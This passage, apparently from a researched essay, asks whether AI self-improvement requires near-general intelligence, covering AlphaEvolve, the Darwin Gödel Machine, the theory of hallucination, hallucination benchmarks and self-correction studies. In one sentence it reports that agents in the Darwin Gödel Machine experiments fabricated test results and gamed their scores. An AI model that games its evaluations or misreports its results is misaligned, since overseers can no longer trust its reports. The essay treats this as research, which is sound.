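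The new features were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view particular lines of a file, replace pieces of text, and have a model choose the best of several attempts at a task. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the cost of access to the models as significant. The final agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones.

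#### What happened without self-modification or the archive

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents could not use their improvements to make further ones, and gains tapered off quickly. In the other, there was no archive and each agent built on the most recent working version, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only the best agent so far would have discarded them.

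Results from the version with a fixed improver suggest that the full system became better at improving agents as well as at solving coding tasks, which strong self-improvement requires. However, the experiment did not compare a late agent with the original one as improvers of the same program, so it was not quite the swap test from Chen, Zhu and Zheng's review.

#### Transfer and successors

The improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks, though unevenly. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the original scaffolding scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved scaffolding 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original scored 23.0% and the evolved version 33.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot made a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from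 20.0% to 24.5%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also saw agents fabricate test results and game their scores.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure that maintains its archive and selects parents. Hyperagents, a later system from 2026, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automated algorithm design, credits it with gains across several domains. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also later, selects agents using a measure based on clades, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. This makes sense because an agent with a mediocre score can still produce excellent offspring.

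### Why false outputs did little harm

Language models generate a lot of bad code. Their output includes calls to functions that don't exist, incorrect versions of algorithms and confident predictions of speedups that don't appear. In AlphaEvolve, these errors mostly waste computing time. The evaluation function scores a program only on what it does, so a false claim about the program has no effect on its score. Novikov and colleagues write that relying on code and automatic evaluation lets them "substantially sidestep LLM hallucinations" and keep the process going for many steps.

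A model that rarely proposes an improvement can still find one if it makes enough attempts. If each proposal has a probability *p* of being an improvement, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one improvement in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and 500 attempts, that is about 99%. If more frequent hallucination halved *p* to 0.5%, the system would need about 1,000 attempts to have the same chance. Hallucination therefore increases the number of attempts needed, but it doesn't prevent improvement unless *p* is close to zero or the model keeps making the same mistake.

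AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing time evaluating a single program, so 500 extra failures at that rate would take 50,000 hours. It reduces this total by first running tests that need little computing time and dropping programs that fail them.

Some of Google's tasks also limited the damage a bad proposal could do. The data-centre formula only ranks machines that another program has already determined can run the job. A bad formula would waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. Similarly, the block sizes used in Gemini's training affect the speed of a multiplication but not its result.

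The other two systems treat bad outputs somewhat differently. AlphaZero learns from lost games as well as won ones, since a loss helps correct evaluations that were too high. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards agents that no longer work but keeps weak ones as possible ancestors of later agents. In all three systems, though, something other than the model's confidence determines which outputs count as good.

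This considerably weakens the argument from hallucination. The first premise, that lasting self-improvement needs reliable judgement of one's own outputs, is plausible if a test or a set of rules can provide the judgement. But then the third premise, that only a nearly general system could have such judgement, is false, because a chess rulebook can provide it without being intelligent. If sceptics instead require the system to judge its outputs without outside help, AlphaZero is a counterexample to the first premise.

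This protection depends on how reliable the check is. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks verifiers from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom. It reports that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with higher-ranked verifiers. This pattern comes from comparing very different studies rather than from a controlled experiment, but it fits Hassabis's view that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than messier fields.

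AlphaEvolve's checks vary in strength. For the 32% speedup, the system compared each new version with the original on random inputs. This can miss rare errors, so human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every input. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. Because these grades come from a model, the protection against hallucination does not cover them.

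### How general the generator has to be

AlphaZero may be the only one of these systems that is really narrow. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses Claude, and both models can discuss history, translate poetry and write code, so the two systems may depend on that generality.

Some evidence supports this. AlphaEvolve performed better with better language models, and worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a single small one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also expect their system's fixed model to limit what it can achieve.

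But its predecessor, FunSearch, helped to discover new mathematics using relatively small models trained only on code, and it did not benefit from larger ones. It needed millions of proposals where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and it could change only a single short function. A broader or stronger model seems to reduce the number of proposals needed and extend the search to harder problems, but there is no sign of a threshold below which improvement is impossible.

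This objection is also hard for sceptics to press. If Gemini 2.0 was general enough to count as near-AGI, the condition was already met by early 2025, and it gives no reason to think that self-improvement is still far off.

### What people still supplied

In each of these systems, people chose the goal and the verifier. DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaZero the rules of its games, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose the coding benchmarks. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an AlphaEvolve user usually has to supply the evaluation function. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a programmer first writes the instructions, an initial example and the evaluator.

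Writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Often they learned what they wanted only after seeing early results. These findings are the strongest evidence here that broad human judgement remains necessary, at least for new and poorly understood problems. AlphaEvolve also cannot handle problems that require someone to carry out experiments by hand.

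The language models also stayed the same during each run of AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Any lasting improvement was in the programs around them or in the code they produced. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version of the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own training script to update its model, but they did not try this because training is expensive. Of the systems here, only AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero changed the weights of their own networks.

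The gains may also run out. AlphaZero cannot improve beyond perfect chess. Coding has no such obvious limit, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not know whether a longer run would have kept improving their agent.

Finally, the gains stay within a fairly small area, so a narrow system can improve itself and remain narrow. Learning chess did not teach AlphaZero to play Go. The Darwin Gödel Machine's better tools helped it with unfamiliar programming languages, but a tool for editing lines of code is unlikely to help with medical diagnosis.

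### Optimisation or self-improvement

Critics may say that these systems merely optimise, because people set up so much of the process. An engineer defines a score, and a program searches for ways to raise it. Chen, Wang and Qu make a similar distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or methods of improvement. They class nearly all of the papers in their survey as bounded.

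This objection is partly right. AlphaZero fits the weak form of self-improvement in Yampolskiy's levels. As its network gets stronger, it produces better games to learn from, but its method of learning from them never changes.

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because only some of its work contributes to self-improvement. Improving a data-centre formula doesn't, but speeding up Gemini's training contributes slightly to AlphaEvolve's own successors. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions it gives its language models, which is a small change to the improver itself. Its results on matrix multiplication were worse when Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off.

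The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to the strong form of self-improvement, because the agent that solves coding tasks also rewrites its own code. It outperformed a version with a fixed improver, which suggests that some of its earlier improvements helped it make later ones. But its underlying model and selection procedure stayed fixed, and 80 rounds are too few to show that the gains would continue.

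The objection therefore works against anyone who presents these systems as the beginning of an intelligence explosion. It does not show that lasting self-improvement requires near-AGI, because weak self-improvement still counts and AlphaZero's lasted. Sceptics could restrict their claim to strong self-improvement, but they would then need an argument other than hallucination, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made its gains with a model that hallucinates.

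## Why language models hallucinate

The Darwin Gödel Machine made progress with a hallucinating model because tests caught the model's mistakes. Where no such test exists, the sceptics' argument depends partly on whether hallucination is temporary or permanent. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech examined its causes in *Why language models hallucinate*. They look at two stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to imitate a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to make its answers more useful.

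### Why true training text still leads to false outputs

Kalai and colleagues show that base models would make errors even if their training text contained no false statements, which are an obvious cause of hallucination. Their proof compares generating valid statements with classifying statements as valid or invalid. Any model that generates statements can also classify them, by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. If it misclassifies statements, it must also generate some invalid ones.

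Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The classification test contains equal shares of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and errors picked at random. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

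Here *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text.

The bound holds because both kinds of misclassification lead to false outputs. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives too little probability to something people write. When *δ* is small, that missing probability has to go to other rejected statements, nearly all of which are errors if errors greatly outnumber valid statements.

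Birthdays are an extreme case of the bound. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364. A model with no information about the people classifies no better than a coin toss, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. If *δ* is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This is close to the error rate of random guessing, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Spelling is at the other extreme. A model can learn its patterns, so misclassification is rare and the bound forces few or no errors. Some mistakes fall in between, and a better model would avoid them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models take in text in chunks rather than letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, spelled out the word and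 correctly counted one D.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can only memorise birthdays, because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it has missed using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If someone reads a long pile of birthday notices and 20% of them are about people who appear only once, then roughly 20% of the next notices will be about people who have not appeared at all. The number of facts a model has seen only once therefore indicates how many it has never seen and so cannot know.

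Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues call this 20% share the singleton rate. Their theorem subtracts 2/364 (about 0.5 percentage points) from this rate, along with a correction for chance variation of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of statements. For 100 million statements the correction is about 1.5 points, so a base model with a *δ* of zero will almost certainly give a false birthday in at least about 18% of its responses, if the questions resemble the training text. With only 10,000 statements the correction would be about 90 points, and the theorem would not set a minimum error rate above zero.

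The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it has no information. But people who write about a birthday usually state the date, so a model that imitates them will usually state one too. If it abstained on every unfamiliar person, *δ* would rise to about 20% and the lower bound would fall to roughly zero. The theorem therefore applies only to models that imitate their training text closely.

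An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or abstentions, and it defined truth differently. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact there is a statement that belongs to the range of documents the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. By that standard, a new mathematical discovery would be a hallucination, and a system that never hallucinated could never discover anything. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by restricting *E* to falsehoods.

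### Calibration and the reward for guessing

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. *δ* is a weak measure of calibration because it checks the model's probabilities at only one threshold.

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. It scores a model on the probability it gives to the text that actually occurs, so a consistently overconfident model could improve its score by scaling its probabilities down. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from a multiple-choice test of GPT-4, in which the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The two matched much less closely after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model through rewards. In a December 2025 talk, also called *Why language models hallucinate*,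 Vempala blamed this on post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

A calibrated model can still hallucinate. If it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365, its probabilities correctly reflect its lack of information, but any date it states will almost certainly be wrong. A model may therefore have useful information about its own uncertainty and still state a falsehood confidently. This is a problem for the second premise of the sceptics' argument, which treats hallucination as proof that a model lacks reliable judgement.

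Developers have an incentive to train models that guess, because most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but abstains when uncertain.

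"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 9), while one that is 95% sure would gain 0.5. Answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

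The Darwin Gödel Machine scored its agents on SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks. Rewarding guesses does less harm there, because a failed program wastes only some computing time and a lucky one may be useful. Guessing does much more harm in a chatbot that answers medical questions, because nobody tests the answer before a patient reads it.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim that no computable model can avoid hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues this using the mathematician Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation. It takes a list of models that a computer could generate and a list of all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, does the same for the second question and the second model, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once.

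The paper extends the result to infinitely many wrong answers per model and then to all computable models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same technique to conclude that hallucination-free language models are "mathematically impossible".

These proofs establish less than that phrase suggests. The prover constructs a function to differ from the models' answers, treats it as the "truth", and counts any departure from it as a hallucination. This doesn't show that people would ask the questions involved, or that the errors are frequent. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves that each model has at least one "nemesis" query, for which its most probable answer is wrong. But if there are 1,000 possible answers, the most probable one may have a probability of little more than 0.1%, so the guaranteed chance of error on that query is tiny.

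*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorems but questions their practical importance. An error that must exist somewhere may be so rare that no user ever encounters it. Similarly, computers are very useful even though there are infinitely many mathematical functions that no computer can calculate.

A system can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe one that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. This system is computable and never hallucinates. It does not contradict the diagonal proofs, because they require a correct answer to every question and so treat an abstention as a failure. But an abstention is not a hallucination if hallucination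 is defined as presenting a falsehood as true.

A chatbot that abstained whenever it had any doubt would rarely be wrong, but few people would want to use it. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or be unable to produce some valid ones. OpenAI's summary of *Why language models hallucinate* describes hallucination as hard to solve fully.

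The inevitability theorems are also a poor basis for the sceptics' claim about AGI. Like Rice's theorem, they apply to an AGI as much as to any other program, so waiting for AGI would not help.

### How errors build up within an answer

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If it dates a battle to the wrong century, it may then name the wrong king and invent a treaty to match. Researchers call this snowballing, and Kalai and colleagues mention it among the causes of hallucination that earlier work identified.

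People often conclude from this that long answers are bound to fail, but that assumes errors are independent and never corrected. Under those assumptions, if each step of an answer has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is less than 0.01%.

Snowballing violates the first assumption, because one error makes the next more likely. Suppose that 90% of answers are on familiar subjects, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and 10% are on unfamiliar ones, with a rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1% per step, but about 81% of 100-step answers contain no errors, compared with 37% before, because most of the errors are in the answers on unfamiliar subjects.

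Correction makes an even larger difference. If a model or an outside check catches and repairs 90% of errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and about 90% of 100-step answers are correct. If the remaining errors are independent, this only delays the problem, since the figure is back to 37% at 1,000 steps. With a perfect test after each step and one independent retry, a step would fail once in 10,000 times, and about 90% of 1,000-step answers would be correct.

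The argument from multiplying errors rests on the assumption that models can't make such corrections without outside help, so it can't be used as evidence that they can't. Multiplying errors are still a real danger in long tasks where nothing checks the intermediate steps.

### Measured hallucination rates

Published hallucination rates range from below 1% to above 80%, largely because the tests measure different things. Some count false claims in ordinary conversations, while others use questions chosen to be difficult. Some let the model search the web.

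#### Answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests what models can recall in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The first version had 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, removed questions that had become too easy and released the current version in October 2026.

It reports accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 30. Its accuracy is 60%, and its net score is 50, the correct answers minus the wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers, so here it is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

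The table shows results for some leading models. The April figures come from Artificial Analysis and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Where a source gives only two of the three measures, the other values are calculated from those two, so they are approximate and the rows may not add up to exactly 100%.

| Model | Version and date | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
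| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | v1, April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | v1, April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has more knowledge than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives over four times as many wrong answers, because it rarely abstains. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in November, at 4%.

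Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best net score was 13. The best score rose to 33 by April 2026 and 44 by September, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first. Gemini 4 Carbon then scored 54 on the harder version.

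#### Answers with web search

HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests models with and without web search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-ups after each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to 30%, and that of GPT-5.2 Thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. Newer models have replaced both, so the absolute rates are out of date.

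Search helped more with finding real sources than with reporting them accurately. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's references that failed the check fell from 38.6% to 7%, while errors in which the source did not support the claim fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A model can find the right paper and still make up its contents. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search fails to find an answer, a model trained to guess will guess anyway.

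#### Developers' own tests

Developers usually test models on questions closer to everyday use and report much lower rates. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, a safety and performance report, found that 0.8% of the Thinking model's claims were false and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. An AI grader with web access checked the claims, so the grader's mistakes could affect both figures.

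More recently, OpenAI has tested models on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, as in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Because these conversations concentrate on known weaknesses, the results will look worse than in a random sample. OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on such conversations, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, but readers cannot tell from a relative reduction how often either model was wrong.

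### Hallucination and generality

If only a nearly general system could judge its own outputs reliably, models should hallucinate less as they become more general. HalluHard gives some support for this. The Decoder reports that, without search, the smallest GPT-5 model hallucinated in 85.1% of cases and the full-size GPT-5 in 71.8%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 79.5% for the small Haiku to 60% for the large Opus.

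Gemini 4 Carbon, the most capable model in November 2026 by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, also had the highest AA-Omniscience net score, one measure of reliability. The index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on it, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and ten ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

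Across developers, though, the pattern is much weaker. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the Intelligence Index and a hallucination rate of 86%. A month earlier, Grok 4.20 had set a record for the lowest hallucination rate, 22%, but scored only 48 on the index while the leaders scored 57. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* describes both results. In September, the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience was 1%, which Artificial Analysis attributes to MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

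More reasoning does not reliably help either. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in computer code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 challenged about 45% of them, while the Pro version, which uses more computation to reason, challenged about 35%. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, who reported the results, said reasoning models often use the extra time to rationalise the nonsense. The Decoder quotes his guess that the later stages of training determine whether a model challenges nonsense, at least once the model is large enough.

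The most likely explanation is that hallucination depends on how many facts a model has learned and how often it guesses when it lacks the answer, and these need not improve together. Larger and more capable models tend to have learned more facts, so there are fewer questions they might get wrong. How often they guess on those questions depends heavily on how their developers trained them.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without good judgement, since one that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B's result may come largely from frequent abstention. The net score is a better guide because it also rewards correct answers, and the models with the highest net scores are all large and general. This is the best evidence here for the sceptics' third premise, but AA-Omniscience covers six broad fields, so a high score requires broad knowledge. A system that improves itself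 in one field needs to recognise its errors only in that field.

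## Whether a model can judge its own outputs

A coding loop can catch an invented function by running the program. Many tasks have no such test, so the model may have to check its own answers. Hallucination then does more harm if the model makes the same mistakes when it judges as when it answers. A model that slips in a long sum may notice the error when it checks the working, but one that has learned the wrong date for a battle will probably write that date and then confirm it.

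### Early tests of self-correction

The simplest way to study whether a model can judge its own outputs is to ask it to review its answer without giving it any new information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it tests the ability a model would need to judge its own training data in a self-improvement loop.

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it several times. They reported that the score rose from 44 to 67 on a task of writing text that includes a list of required concepts. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this comparison was flawed because the instructions for the critique explained the task more fully than those for the first answer. When Huang and colleagues gave the model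 fuller instructions from the start, its first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

They also tested self-correction on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Each model answered, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again. No model did better after reviewing its work:

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
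| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered samples of only 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

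Earlier studies had found gains because they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, because it never reviewed a correct answer and so could not replace one with a wrong answer. On a multiple-choice test, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out one of the options. GPT-3.5 could often find the right answer on a later attempt, but it could not reliably tell which answers needed another attempt.

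The wording of the request caused some of the damage. Asking a model to report serious problems may suggest that there are some. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama-2 only to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell to 58% after one review, compared with 43.5% when they asked it to find problems. These experiments therefore measured both poor judgement and a tendency to comply with the request.

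### Self-correction in newer models

Newer models have replaced all of these, and recent results are more mixed. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with publicly available weights on GSM8K, on yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and on questions about cause and correlation (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. In some other cases it raised accuracy, by more than 25 percentage points for two models.

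A model that revises its answers can become more accurate overall while still spoiling many that were right. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 right ones to wrong. Its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but those 44 were 19.1% of the answers it had first gotten right. A first score of 17.4% is very low for this model, so part of the gain may have come from second answers that were easier for the scoring program to read. Zhang warns that the way a program extracts answers can alter the results.

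Whether revision pays depends partly on how good the model already is. Let *A* be its accuracy before revision, *R* the share of wrong answers that it repairs and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 2% of its right ones. If it starts at 60% accuracy, it gains 12 points and loses 1.2. If it starts at 95%, it gains 1.5 points and loses 1.9. The same skill at checking makes the more accurate model slightly worse, because it has few errors left to correct and many right answers to break. A strong model can therefore fail a self-correction test without being a poor judge.

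How well a model corrects itself also depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Finding such a combination can be very hard, but checking one is easy. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

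Gains were smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed wrong answers to right ones on 10.6% of the questions but right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, for a net gain of about 1.3 points. On a third benchmark, which covers many kinds of reasoning problems, self-correction tended to help more with the kinds whose answers were easier to check.

Stav and colleagues found that self-correction improved the five models' combined results on every benchmark, a much more favourable result than the one from 2023. However, they compared a revised answer with a single first answer. Using the same computation to generate several fresh answers and take a majority vote might work as well or better. Huang and colleagues tested this against a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and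 majority voting scored 88.2%.

Further rounds of revision seem to add little. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, let six models revise their answers up to five times. When the models wrote answers in their own words, accuracy rose in the first one or two rounds and then levelled off or fell. When they chose from a list of options, they seldom abandoned a wrong first choice.

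Reasoning models already check some of their work without being asked. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), most of this checking confirms the first answer they reach, and the accuracy of that answer largely determines the final accuracy. This does not prove that the models check badly, since a correct answer should be confirmed, but it suggests that most of their advantage comes from reaching better first answers.

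Models can be good at spotting errors they did not make. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in models' written reasoning, and the models often detected and corrected them as they continued. But a planted mistake may contradict what the model would otherwise have written, whereas the model will judge a mistake to be correct if it comes from the model's own false belief.

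### How a flawed judge can still help

A self-improvement loop can work with an imperfect judge because it can discard answers instead of repairing them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and a judge accepts 54 of the right answers (90%) and 12 of the wrong ones (30%). If the model trains on the 66 accepted answers, 82% of its training data will be right, compared with 60% of its original answers.

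If the judge instead accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, it keeps 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so the set is still 60% right. This judge accepts right answers as often as the other one, but it is useless as a filter because it cannot tell them from wrong ones.

Let *J* be the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Filtering raises accuracy when *J* is positive and lowers it when *J* is negative. *J* is 0.6 for the useful judge and 0 for the useless one.

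*Rate or Fate?* (2026) extends this idea to repeated training with a noisy verifier. In its mathematical model, wrong answers gradually die out if *J* is positive, and judging errors mainly slow the process down. If *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. The sceptics' first premise, that lasting self-improvement needs reliable judgement, is therefore too strong if "reliable" means nearly always right, because the judge only has to favour right answers over wrong ones.

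An overall *J* can be misleading, however, when the judge shares some of the false beliefs that cause errors. Suppose that 10 of the 40 wrong answers repeat a false belief and the other 30 are careless slips. The judge accepts all 10 of the first kind and only 2 of the slips. It has still accepted 12 of the 40, and the accepted set is still 82% right. But the share of answers repeating the false belief has risen from 10% of the original set to 15% of the accepted set. Training on the accepted set would improve the model on average while reinforcing the false belief.

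Even external checks have this problem in a milder form. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment on training with test suites that accept some wrong programs. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common in any of the three model families, as the theory predicts for a positive *J*. Yet close to half of the wrongly granted reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on certain tasks, which an average over all tasks would not reveal.

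### The generation-verification gap

Researchers can measure directly how much a model gains from filtering its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this the generation-verification gap. They define it as

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

Here *f* is the generator, *g* is the verifier, and *J*( ) is average performance on the task, not the *J* of the previous example. When a model judges its own outputs, *f* and *g* are the same model. In the filtering example, the gap is 82% minus 60%, or 22 points.

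Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, because a gap of 2 points means more for a model that is already 97% right than for one that is 50% right. For a single question, the relative gap is the gain from filtering divided by the largest possible gain. If filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 82%, the relative gap is 22 out of a possible 40 points, or 55%.

They had models from 2024 and earlier produce 128 answers to each question, score every answer and keep the ones with high scores. The results varied greatly by task:

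- On school maths, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap, though a modest one. It was between 2 and 3 points for Qwen-2 72B, a large model from Alibaba. Most very small models gained nothing.
- On Sudoku puzzles with a 4 × 4 grid, Qwen-2 72B got 8.8% right, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller versions gained almost nothing.
- On factual questions, the gap was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% correctly.

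The Sudoku result is surprising because the rules for checking a grid are simple, and a program of a few lines could apply them perfectly. But a language model has to apply them through its own reasoning, and the smaller models apparently could not do this reliably.

Song and colleagues also found that, with a suitable scoring method, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. This partly supports the sceptics, because self-judging does seem to require a minimum of ability. But in 2024 Qwen-2 72B was already able enough to judge its own Sudoku answers, and few people would call that model close to AGI.

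*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) complicates this trend, reporting that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models become stronger, they get better at checking models from other families but worse at checking themselves. One likely reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are the ones it is most likely to judge correct. If so, making models more capable will not automatically make them reliable judges of their own outputs.

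#### Why facts are a special case

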